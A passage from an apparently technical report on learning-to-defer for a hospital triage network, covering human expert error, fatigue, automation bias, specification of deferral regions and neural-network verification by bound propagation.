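The router decides which patients the clinicians see, so their error rate on deferred patients depends on the router even if $\alpha(x)$ never changes. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments on CIFAR-100, the simulated expert was right 94% of the time on 50 of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest, so its overall accuracy was about 48%. It was right on 64.4% of the images that a confidence rule deferred, and on 76.1% of those that a router trained with Mozannar and Sontag's loss deferred.

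Real people can also be less accurate than assumed. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied the task of telling whether an animal is present in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time on the images used to set the router's thresholds. The researchers then asked 198 online participants to label images the router had deferred. When participants had no information about the AI model, they were right 58.4% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

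Different people labelled the two sets, so the router did not necessarily cause the whole drop. But the participants also tended to do worse on the images the model got wrong, and deferral is of little use if the human is guessing on those cases. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images it classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong.

To check its assumption that clinicians err on at most 5% of deferred patients, the hospital should run the frozen router on past patients and count the clinicians' errors only on those the router would have deferred. If the decisions were independent, up to 38 errors in a sample of 1,000 such patients would support the 5% limit at 95% confidence. This method accounts for the mix of patients the router defers, but it can't show whether the clinicians will decide differently once the network is in use.

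### Fatigue and workload

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of cancer-free cases correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. They also found that, of the 2,571 annotators in CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for small photographs, nine passed the attention checks but lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. Chance could explain some of these nine cases, and the drop among the radiologists is more worrying for a hospital.

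If the expert's accuracy changes over time, the best routing rule changes too, because it depends on the value of $\alpha(x)$ at the time of the decision. For the earlier patient, the network has a 0.97 chance of being right and the rested clinician has a 0.99 chance, so the system should defer. If the clinician's chance has fallen to 0.95 by the evening, the network should answer. A router trained without regard to time has to treat both cases alike. The consistency results for its training loss don't solve this, because they concern the average over the whole day.

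The network also changes the clinicians' work by taking the easy cases, so records from before its installation can't show how clinicians cope with a shift of only difficult ones. Time pressure may also make errors worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, experts abandoned a correct initial judgement after wrong advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure. Their performance was worse under pressure, although the sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics.

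### Knowing that the network deferred

Most evaluations of deferral combine the network's answers with decisions that people made on their own. This assumes that clinicians decide the same way when they know the network has deferred as they do when working without it. Two experiments tested this assumption and got different results.

Bondi and colleagues showed each participant 80 deferred images, some with the message that the AI model had deferred. Participants were right on 61.9% of the images with only this message and 58.4% of those with no message. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder when they expected a difficult image.

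In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, first in three cases without AI and then in six with it. For 134 of the clinicians, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the AI's wrong predictions and a few of its correct ones.

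The main analysis covered only the conditions on which the AI deferred or would have deferred. Without AI, clinicians failed to treat 31% of the conditions that needed treatment. After a deferral, they failed to treat 42%, a statistically significant increase. The rate of unnecessary treatment hardly changed, from 40% to 41%. Accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but the difference was not significant.

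One possible explanation is that clinicians took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Another is that the AI still showed predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn clinicians' attention to those. This would matter less at the hospital, where the network defers on the whole patient. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may therefore help, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

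If the hospital's deferral notice had the same effect and a quarter of deferred patients were urgent, the 11-point rise in missed emergencies would add $20{,}000\times 0.25\times 0.11=550$ errors a year, all of the more dangerous kind. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, describes a more encouraging study by Hemmer and colleagues, in which people performed better when an AI system delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. The hospital can't predict from these studies whether its notice would help or hurt, so it has to run its own test.

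Several other trials test AI advice rather than deferral, so the clinician sees the AI's answer before deciding. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases of respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with predictions from a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with predictions from a systematically biased one. Adding image-based explanations of the biased predictions recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

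Training doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning when the recommendations were free of errors and 73.3% when three of the six contained planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one planted error, in which the AI supported a wrong diagnosis with a test result that the physicians had never received.

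Helpful advice can also make experts more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), advice from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians resisted 92% of the model's wrong recommendations when no cited source supported them, but only 35% when one did.

These results matter for deferral if the hospital shows the network's most likely category beside a deferred patient. Bondi and colleagues found that participants were right 57.8% of the time when they saw the model's prediction and 60.2% when they didn't. On images the model got wrong, those who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. The hospital should therefore hide the prediction. Asking clinicians to record their own judgement first may not be enough. Bihorac mentions an experiment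 with 48 physicians and recorded heart sounds in which this did not improve overall accuracy.

None of these experiments shows how alert clinicians remain to rare emergencies. If the network deferred on every infant with a saturation below 85%, those infants would make up one in 200 of the hospital's deferred patients. In Jabbour and colleagues' deferral study, by contrast, half the AI-assisted cases involved a deferral, and the whole survey took about 20 minutes. The hospital could mix past cases of infants with saturations below 85% into the clinicians' ordinary work and count the errors. It would need 59 independent decisions without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate on these cases is at most 5%.

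### Availability

The deferral loss has no term for a patient whom nobody sees in time. The hospital's network defers about 55 patients a day. If the clinicians can see 60, they keep up on average. But if an outbreak lowers the acceptance rate from 80% to 75%, about 68 patients a day need a clinician, and the queue grows by about eight a day. An attacker could also cause such a queue. When a car hands control back to its driver, even a delay of seconds may be too long.

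*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) notes that earlier work on deferral neglected limited human capacity. The paper accounts for capacity but assumes that human reviewers are always right. A tired clinician with a long queue violates both the assumption of unlimited capacity and the assumption of perfect accuracy.

### The recorded category

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) includes true labels that are independent of the human experts in its list of often unrealistic requirements. If the label in the hospital's record is just the clinician's decision, the clinicians' measured error rate is zero, whatever their real one is. The network's measured error rate is then how often it disagrees with them, so a network that copied all their decisions, mistakes included, would also have a measured error rate of zero.

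Random mistakes in the records have the opposite effect. If the network's true error rate is 0.5% and 1% of the recorded categories are wrong for unrelated reasons, the measured rate is about 1.5%. This network meets the 1% limit but would almost certainly fail a large test.

Research data sets have the same problem. For CIFAR-10H, *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) takes the majority vote of an image's annotators as its true category and one of those annotators, chosen at random, as the expert. The expert's own vote therefore helped to decide the true category. Bondi and colleagues also took their labels from a consensus of volunteers, which had agreed with experts on 96% of a separate set of images. Their AI model's measured error rate was 2.8%, so mistakes in the labels could be as common as mistakes by the model.

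Jabbour and colleagues had several physicians review each patient's chart afterwards for the 45 cases in their deferral study. The hospital could do the same for a random sample. The sample should include patients the hospital sent home, since a missed emergency may never appear in its own records.

### What simulated experts hide

Many studies of deferral involve no humans. According to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), large public data sets with several real experts are so scarce that most authors create expert answers by adding errors to the correct labels. In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023), the simulated expert for CIFAR-100 is right with probability 0.94 or 0.75 on the first 20, 40 or 60 classes and guesses on the others. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) uses experts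 who are right 94% of the time on two assigned animal classes and 75% of the time on other animals, and who guess on everything else. Some experts in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* are always right on three classes.

A simulated expert of this kind is as accurate on a blurred image as on a clear one of the same class. A router can therefore defer the hardest images in an assigned class, and the expert will still get 94% of them right. Bondi and colleagues' human participants did much worse on images that the model found hard. Most simulated experts also never tire, and none reacts to a deferral notice. Good results with simulated experts show that a training method can find a clear division of labour when one exists, but they can't support the hospital's 5% figure.

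*FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection data set, is more realistic because its simulated experts make errors that depend on the features of each case. It does not use a second trained model as the expert, because two models of the same type may agree more than a model and a human would. CIFAR-10H has real human labels, but when Montreuil and colleagues tested their decoupled loss on it, the person behind each "expert" could change from image to image, so the router could not learn any individual's strengths.

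Assuming a perfect human also understates the expected loss from deferral. In the main loss function that Singh and colleagues use, a deferred case incurs only a review fee. They also give a version for humans who err at a rate $\epsilon$, in which deferring an urgent patient incurs the fee plus $\epsilon$ times the loss from a missed emergency. With a fee of 1, a loss of 100 for a missed emergency and $\epsilon=15\%$, the expected loss from deferring that patient is 16 instead of 1.

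### Methods for changing, scarce or overloaded experts

Mou and colleagues address fatigue by giving the router a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next. The network receives each new input together with the most recent known result of the expert's decisions. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this system was consistently more accurate than one that ignored time. The experts were simulated, although those for the photographs followed the accuracy curves of real annotators. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead builds a model of fatigue into training and flips the human's labels with a probability that depends on the modelled fatigue.

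A router that remembers a clinician's past results creates new difficulties for the hospital. It learns whether the clinician was right only when it defers a patient to them. If it stops deferring after a run of mistakes, it can't learn that the clinician has recovered after a break. Its decision also depends on both the patient and the past results, so a proof that it defers throughout a region of inputs would have to cover every possible history.

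Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, allow experts to come and go and their accuracy to drift. For each case, the system receives the list of available experts, chooses a category or an expert, and finds out only whether that choice was right. Their theorem bounds the regret, meaning the expected loss over $T$ cases beyond that of the best fixed linear strategy. Under several conditions, including a zero minimizability gap for the surrogate loss, the regret is at most of order

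$$\big(BN^{3/2}\rho+1\big)\,T^{2/3},$$

where $N$ is the number of categories plus experts, $B$ limits the size of the weights and $\rho$ the size of the inputs. The average regret per case shrinks as $T$ grows, but slowly. With two categories, three experts and $B=\rho=1$, the expression is about 26,000 for 100,000 patients, even before multiplying by the constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

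The algorithm sometimes chooses at random so that it can learn about options it would not otherwise try. At the rate the theorem uses, it would choose at random for about 3,200 of the first 100,000 patients. It would assign some of these patients a random category, which no hospital could accept for an infant in respiratory failure.

Leitão and colleagues also object that standard training needs a human decision on every past case. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) trains a model to predict when each expert is right, from as few as 20 labelled examples per expert, and uses its predictions to fill in the missing decisions. This may be good enough for training, but the hospital can't count generated decisions as evidence when it calculates a bound. With only the 20 real examples, the 95% upper bound on a clinician's error rate would be about 14% even if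 they got every one right.

The system can also choose what information the expert sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that picks an expert and can, for a fee, give that expert an additional source of information, such as retrieved documents. The best rule finds the option with the lowest expected loss for each expert, counting the fee and including the option of no advice, and then compares the experts. For example, a clinician who does worse than a colleague when neither has a blood test result may be the better choice when given one. Training can use records that lack some of the sources, but every record must include the true label and each expert's decision without advice.

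Capping the share of cases deferred is a simple way to limit workload. Bondi and colleagues chose thresholds that deferred about 1% of images, which they estimated would cut human review time from 302 hours a month to at most 3. At the hospital, a cap could force the network to decide an infant's case itself on a busy day, so it would have to exempt the patients who must always see a clinician.

Pearson, Alves and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that no single deferral policy is reliable when the cases change. Their systems estimate the models' uncertainty due to limited knowledge and use that estimate to choose between policies. Both methods outperformed existing ones in fraud detection while allowing for limited capacity and missing human decisions. The hospital would have to test the switching rule along with the policies, since the rule determines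 which patients each policy handles.

Verified deferral needs none of these assumptions about clinicians, but only because it guarantees less. A proof that the network hands over every infant in $R$ would still hold if no clinician were on duty, or if the clinicians failed to treat 42% of the infants who needed treatment.

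## Specifying the inputs on which the network should defer

To prove that its network defers throughout a region of inputs, the hospital must first define that region. The region for the infants is easy to define as age below one year and saturation below 85%. "Cases the network isn't fit to judge" and "unfamiliar scans" are much harder to define, but these are the cases where the hospital most wants a human to decide.

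### Why nobody can write down the ideal region

Once the hospital has trained its network, the deferral loss is lowest if the router defers on the region

$$D^*=\{x:\ \alpha(x)-c(x)\;\geq\;\eta_{h(x)}(x)\},$$

where $\eta_{h(x)}(x)$ is the probability that the network's answer is right, and $\alpha(x)$ and $c(x)$ are again the clinician's chance of being right and the fee. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the rule in this form for a fixed classifier. They add that ambiguity is a reason to defer only if it favours the expert, so of two patients about whom the network is equally unsure, one may belong in $D^*$ and the other not.

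The hospital can only estimate these two probabilities. Data from past patients can't determine them at a single input, and $\alpha(x)$ changes as clinicians tire, so $D^*$ would be different in the evening. Using the network's own estimates instead would make the proof trivial. For example, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) defines the region to reject as the inputs whose score is at or below a threshold. A router that uses the same score and threshold defers on this region by definition, even if the score is poor.

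The specification therefore has to come from outside the network. The hospital can make the specified region somewhat larger than $D^*$, since including a patient whom the network could have judged takes up a few minutes of a clinician's time. Leaving out a patient who needed a human is worse, because the proof then gives that patient no protection.

### Noisy outcomes and lack of data

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces ambiguity rejection to two causes. The outcome may be partly random given the measurements, or the model may be too simple for the true pattern, as when a straight boundary has to separate two classes that meet along a curve. More data of the same kind would not fix either problem. Novelty rejection applies to unfamiliar inputs, which may come from gaps in the training set, changes in the population, broken sensors or deliberate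 tampering.

Suppose half the adults with an oxygen saturation of 92% and a heart rate of 110 are urgent cases. A network given only these two measurements can't do better than a coin toss on such patients, however many of them it trains on. The region of ambiguous inputs lies in the middle of the data, so the hospital can map it by counting outcomes. The region where the network lacks data contains every input far from those of past patients. It may be unbounded, and the hospital has almost no records from which to estimate the network's error rate there.

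The reason to defer to a human also differs between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. A clinician can help with an ambiguous patient only by noticing something the measurements leave out. If the patient's condition is unfamiliar, the clinician may have learned about it elsewhere, even if the hospital has never recorded a case.

Low confidence is a reasonable sign that an input is ambiguous, but a poor sign that it is unfamiliar. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) cites a proof that networks of a very common type are overconfident far from their training data. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) addresses this by also modelling how densely the training data cover each part of the input space, so that confidence provably falls far from the data. But as Bitterwolf and colleagues point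 out, this gives no useful guarantee for unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones.

Distance is also a bad measure of how unfamiliar an image is. Moving a 256 by 256 pixel scan one pixel to the left changes thousands of its 65,536 numbers but leaves it as familiar as before, while a fracture of a kind that no training scan contained may change only a few dozen. Any boundary around the "unfamiliar scans" would have to separate these cases. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, consider it practically impossible to express even "road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point about stop signs, and add that anyone who could write such a definition could program the detector directly, without machine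 learning.

### Ranges and perturbation balls

Verification therefore relies on substitutes for the region that people have in mind.

| Region | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges of measured variables | Groups that staff can define by a few readings | Anything that nobody measures |
| Perturbation balls around past inputs | Small changes to known cases | New cases outside every ball |
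| Patterns in the network's internal features | Varied inputs that the network processes alike | Differences that the network ignores |
| Inputs that another network flags | Visual ideas such as "unfamiliar scan" | Inputs that this other network fails to flag |

Ranges are the easiest to read and check. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, on which *Reluplex* (2017) tested an early verifier for neural networks. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) still includes it, with ten properties and 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Pilots can read such properties and object to them, but may not have done so. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) notes that the quality and relevance of the competition's expert-written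 specifications remain unclear.

A range also can't cover a feature that isn't measured. Clinicians would want to see any infant with blue lips, but lip colour isn't one of the hospital's four measurements.

For images, researchers mostly use perturbation balls around individual examples, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes as still the most widely studied regions. Bitterwolf and colleagues applied them to a problem close to deferral. They wanted a network to have low confidence throughout a ball around each image that belongs to none of its classes, so that the system could call a human. They computed an upper limit on confidence over the whole ball and trained the network to lower that limit.

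One network sorted photographs into ten classes, none of them apes. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, the network's confidence provably stayed below 22.7% under any change of up to 1% of the brightness range in each pixel, where the lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%. The network classified 90.1% of ordinary images correctly, the same as a network with normal training.

The guarantee was weakest where the unfamiliar images looked most like familiar ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits and measured how often a random digit received higher confidence than a random image of something else. For unaltered handwritten letters, the figure was 99.0%. When attackers could change each pixel of the letters by up to 30% of the brightness range, the guaranteed minimum was 3.3%, and actual attacks reduced the measured figure to 53.8%, barely better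 than chance. For greyscale photographs under the same changes, the guaranteed minimum was 99.4%.

Balls also cover little of $R$. Suppose the hospital takes 300 past infants from $R$ and allows each one's age to vary by one month, saturation by 1 percentage point, heart rate by 5 beats and temperature by 0.2 °C in either direction. If the saturations in $R$ run from 50% to 85%, the heart rates from 60 to 220 and the temperatures from 34 to 42 °C, all 300 balls together fill at most 0.9% of $R$. Real infants' measurements cluster, so the balls would contain more than 0.9% of future patients, but the hospital would need testing to know the actual share.

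The problem is worse for images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) compared handwritten digits of the same class. Even the two most similar images differed in some pixel by much more than 5% of the brightness range, the largest change that the 2021 verification competition allowed. Balls around the training images covered none of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) therefore calls this way of writing specifications "extremely overfitted".

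To specify larger regions, Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, recommend grouping nearby examples with the same label and verifying a ball around the centre of each group. Chehade, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LEVIS*, search for the largest balls on which a network meets a given requirement. They combine many balls because the full region is often non-convex and in several pieces. Their method starts from the network's behaviour, so at the hospital it would find the inputs on which the network defers, and staff would still have to compare these with the inputs on which it should defer.

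### Regions in the network's internal features

Two images of the same digit may differ in most pixels and still activate many of the same neurons. Geng and colleagues therefore define regions by activation patterns. For each class, they list the neurons that are active for at least a share $\delta$ of that class's training images, and separately those that are inactive for at least that share. An input belongs to the class's region if it activates every neuron on the first list and none on the second.

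With $\delta=0.99$, the pattern for the digit 1 matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit (84%) and no other test images. A verifier then proved that the network labels every possible input with this pattern as a 1. With $\delta=1$, the list is shorter, so the pattern matched 1,124 images of the digit but also eight images of other digits. With $\delta=0.90$, it matched only 126. Such regions can have complicated shapes in the input space. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes regions defined on internal layers as unions of many convex pieces, whereas a set of ranges is a single box.

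The hospital could look for a pattern of neuron activations shared by past cases that needed a human, and prove that the network defers on every input that produces that pattern. But the pattern depends on the network's weights, so retraining changes which inputs it covers, and clinicians cannot tell from a list of neurons whether it describes the right patients. A network may also fail to defer on an unusual scan because its neurons respond as they would to a normal one, in which case no activation pattern can separate the two scans.

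Cheng and colleagues ran into this difficulty with a network from Audi that suggests where a car should drive next. They tried to train a classifier to recognise, from the network's late layers, whether there was traffic in the adjacent lanes, but it did hardly better than chance. They suspect that a network's late layers discard information that its output doesn't depend on.

### Regions defined by another network

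Where the late layers do hold the information, Cheng and colleagues define the region with such a classifier, which they call an input property characterizer. People label images according to whether the road bends strongly to the right, and the characterizer learns to predict these labels from the values in a late layer of the driving network. The verifier then looks for values in that layer that the characterizer classifies as a right bend but for which the driving network's output is to steer left. If there are none, the property holds for every image that the characterizer classifies as a right bend. The verifier only has to analyse the last few layers, so the method is feasible for networks with millions of neurons.

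Allowing every possible value in the late layer would usually make the proof fail, so Cheng and colleagues consider only the range of values seen in training. A monitor checks each new image and warns if its late-layer values fall outside that range. At the hospital, the warning could trigger a deferral. Using data from one stretch of a German motorway, they proved with this method that the Audi network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on.

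Xie and colleagues use a separate network, which they call a specification network. If one network $g$ detects stop signs and another network $f$ drives the car, the property is that whenever $g(x)$ is "yes", $f(x)$ is "decelerate". The verifier receives the equations of both networks and searches for an image that breaks this rule. To avoid shared mistakes, they advise training $g$ on different data from $f$ and preferably with a different architecture, whereas Cheng and colleagues' characterizer uses the driving network's own features and so can miss what that network misses. Using a separate network means that the verifier has to analyse two whole networks. In the main tests of this kind of property, no network had more than three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the traffic-sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels. The verifier proved the property for all the traffic-sign networks and found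 counterexamples for the digit networks, apart from one test that ran out of time.

They also define a region of familiar inputs. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and a large error suggests that the input is unlike the training data. Xie and colleagues exclude inputs with large errors, because they want to prove that a network classifies familiar images correctly. The hospital would want the opposite. If $a$ is the autoencoder and $\epsilon$ the largest error for a familiar scan, the requirement would be

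$$\forall x \text{ with } d(x,a(x))>\epsilon:\quad r(x)=1 .$$

When Xie and colleagues left out the autoencoder, the counterexamples often looked like random noise, which they consider of little value. Such counterexamples would be useful for deferral, because a broken scanner might produce a similar image, which the network should hand to a human. The proof would still not cover unfamiliar scans that the autoencoder reproduces well.

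A related approach describes images by the settings of a program that generates them. *CAMUS* (2019) uses a simulator, so the region can be defined by ranges of meaningful settings. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a learned generator, and its guarantee holds only to the extent that the generated images resemble real ones.

### How often the other network is wrong

Let $D$ be the set of inputs that experts would want deferred, and suppose a verifier has proved that the router defers whenever $g(x)=1$. An input in $D$ that the router fails to defer must then be one that $g$ failed to flag, so

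$$\Pr[X\in D,\ r(X)=0]\;\leq\;\Pr[X\in D,\ g(X)=0]=\gamma .$$

Cheng and colleagues conclude that if the characterizer is imperfect, the guarantee is only statistical, with probability $1-\gamma$. They also require the network to behave safely on the training images the characterizer misses.

$1-\gamma$ is misleading for rare cases. Suppose 0.1% of the hospital's patients have a scan that experts would call unfamiliar, and $g$ misses one in five of these scans. Then $\gamma$ is 0.02% and the guarantee is 99.98%, but the proof doesn't cover 20 of the 100 patients a year who need it. If $g$ never flagged anything, the proof would be worthless, but the guarantee would still be 99.9%.

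The hospital should instead measure the share of $D$ that $g$ misses, which is $\gamma/\Pr[X\in D]$. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at most 1%, it must test $g$ on about 300 randomly chosen unfamiliar scans and find no misses. The result holds only while the unfamiliar scans remain of the same kinds, and new kinds may well appear. An attacker can also alter a scan so that $g$ doesn't flag it.

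### A simple rule instead of a proof

If a hospital can specify the inputs on which the network should defer, it can also write a rule that sends those patients to a clinician before the network processes their cases. The rule works regardless of what the network would have done, so it is unclear what a proof about the network would add.

Engineers already build systems this way. *GURU* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a simple verified component takes over from a complicated one whenever the system nears the edge of its safe range. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds a final layer that corrects any output that breaks a constraint. This guarantees safety for all 45 ACAS Xu networks without proving anything about the original networks. Such a layer could raise the score for "defer" above all others whenever an infant's saturation is below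 85%.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center give the most thorough example in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They start from large tables that give the right collision-avoidance advice for each combination of readings. They train a network to reproduce a table, check it on every entry and store the entries it gets wrong. The system looks up each input in the stored list first and uses the network only if the input isn't there. The advice is then right for every table entry, however inaccurate the network is, although a less accurate network needs a longer list.

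The objection is correct for the infants. The rule compares two numbers with two limits, so a programmer can check it in minutes, and the hospital should install it. A proof about the network could serve as a backup in case a software update removes the rule, but it wouldn't protect against a mistake in the region, such as somebody entering the limit as 0.85 instead of 85 in both the rule and the proof.

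A rule has to trust its readings, which may be noisy or false, but this is a weak objection to using one when the region consists of ranges. If an attacker can shift the saturation by 3 percentage points, the hospital can raise the limit in the rule to 88%, as it would in the specification for a proof. An attacker who can rewrite the patient's age defeats both the rule and the proof. The rule may even be safer, because it can read the sensor directly while the attacker alters only the network's copy. The objection is stronger when the rule relies on a network to recognise unfamiliar scans, since an attacker can fool that network too. A learned component then needs a proof, but it may be that network rather than the router.

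Another reply, that some regions are too complex to check for each new case, does not apply to the hospital. Its rounded measurements have about 80 million possible combinations, and a table with one bit for each would take 10 MB, so a rule could cover any region. Aircraft have tighter memory limits. According to Christensen and colleagues, the full collision-avoidance tables need hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer has 512 MB of memory.

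Proofs can help here by shortening the list of exceptions. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier system that divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to find those in which the network always agreed with the table. It stored table entries only for the other boxes, which took up 162 kB or less in the best versions. The proofs covered every point in a box, whereas Christensen and colleagues' own check covers only the points in the table. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) also proves part of the input space safe in advance, and lets a run-time shield replace unsafe actions elsewhere. The shield still has to work out which part each input belongs to, so the method still needs a region that a computer can check quickly.

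The saving also depends on the network usually being correct in the region that matters. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that the ACAS Xu networks matched the table in only about 57% to 70% of the states in which an aircraft needs to manoeuvre. If the hospital's network deferred on only 60% of $R$, a list of exceptions would be longer and more complicated than a rule for the whole region.

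Some conditions for deferring are easier to verify in advance for all inputs than to check for each new one. For example, a hospital might want the network to defer on any scan for which a small alteration could change its answer. Checking this for a new scan means searching through an enormous number of alterations before the patient can get a result. A verifier can do the search once for all possible scans, without needing a list of them, at least if the network is small.

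Finally, some systems can't be wrapped in a rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor works only if the system exposes the relevant information while running. A sealed device may not. Hendrickx and colleagues also describe integrated designs, in which prediction and rejection are inseparable functions of one model, though an engineer can usually still filter the inputs before they reach it. A proof requires access to the weights, and whoever has that access can usually add a rule too. The main exception is an outside assessor, such as a regulator, who can examine the weights but doesn't control how hospitals install the network.

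### Choosing a region and checking it

The hospital can work from possible harms towards a region:

1. List the ways in which a wrong answer from the network could cause serious harm that nobody can reverse, and describe the patients at risk in clinical terms.
2. For each group, ask why a human should decide. If clinicians do no better than the network, these patients need something else, such as a further test.
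3. State the conditions under which the hospital intends to use the network, which aviation regulators call the operational design domain. Put everything outside them into the region, including missing and impossible readings.
4. Describe the remaining groups by ranges of measurements where possible, and use a learned region only where ranges fail.
5. Widen the limits by the largest measurement error or tampering that the claim should cover.
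6. Ask clinicians who haven't seen the region which cases a human must decide, and compare their answers with it.
7. Install a rule wherever a computer can check the region quickly, and use proofs where it can't.

The comparison in step 6 should include invented cases near the limits, since these are easy to invent and may not turn up in the records for months. For example, a child of 13 months with a saturation of 80% is outside $R$, but probably no clinician would leave that child to the network.

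Checking only patients inside the region $R$ can't reveal who is missing from it. A random sample of patients outside $R$ may also fail to include anyone who belongs in it. If 0.05% of the patients outside $R$ should see a human, a random sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The hospital should add cases that are more likely to reveal a gap, such as incident reports and patients whom the network judged wrongly with high confidence. These cases can reveal that a kind of patient is missing, but the hospital can't use them to estimate how many patients are missing because they aren't a random sample.

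Clinicians will disagree about whether some cases need human review. If there are few such cases, the hospital can include them all in the deferral region and accept the extra work. If there are many, the hospital has not yet decided which patients need human review, and it should do so before asking for a proof.

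## Proving that the network defers throughout a region

Once the hospital has chosen its region $R$, it may want a proof about the network itself, perhaps to satisfy a regulator. A verifier takes as input the weights, the limits of the region and a condition on the output that means "defer".

### Writing deferral as a condition on the output

If the network has an extra output for "defer", as in Mozannar and Sontag's design, the condition is that this score exceeds every class score:

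$$g_\perp(x)>g_k(x)\quad\text{for every class } k.$$

Verifiers search for violations, so the hospital asks whether any input in $R$ gives some class a score at least as high as $g_\perp$. With two classes, this means checking two linear inequalities, each comparing one class's score with $g_\perp$.

If the router instead compares confidence with a threshold $\tau$, the condition is $\max_k p_k(x)<\tau$. The softmax makes this nonlinear, but with two classes the confidence depends only on the difference between the scores, and the condition becomes

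$$|g_1(x)-g_2(x)|<\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

For a threshold of 0.99, the right-hand side is about 4.6. With more classes, the verifier must include the softmax in the network or use a bound like the one derived below for unfamiliar images.

Most verifiers read such conditions in a standard language, VNN-LIB. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a new version in 2026 added support for nonlinear operations and for properties that involve several networks. Support for several networks helps a hospital whose router and classifier are separate.

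### Bounding the output

The cheapest way to prove the condition is to calculate limits that the output can't exceed. Interval bound propagation starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and works through the network one layer at a time. If a layer computes $y=Wx+b$ from inputs between $l$ and $u$, its outputs lie between

$$W^+l+W^-u+b\quad\text{and}\quad W^+u+W^-l+b,$$

where $W^+$ contains the positive weights, $W^-$ contains the negative ones, and zeros fill the gaps. An output is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and those with negative weights are at their lower limits. Most networks that researchers verify then apply the function $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$ in each neuron. ReLU never decreases as $z$ grows, so the verifier can simply apply it to both limits.

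A tiny network shows how this works and where it fails. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

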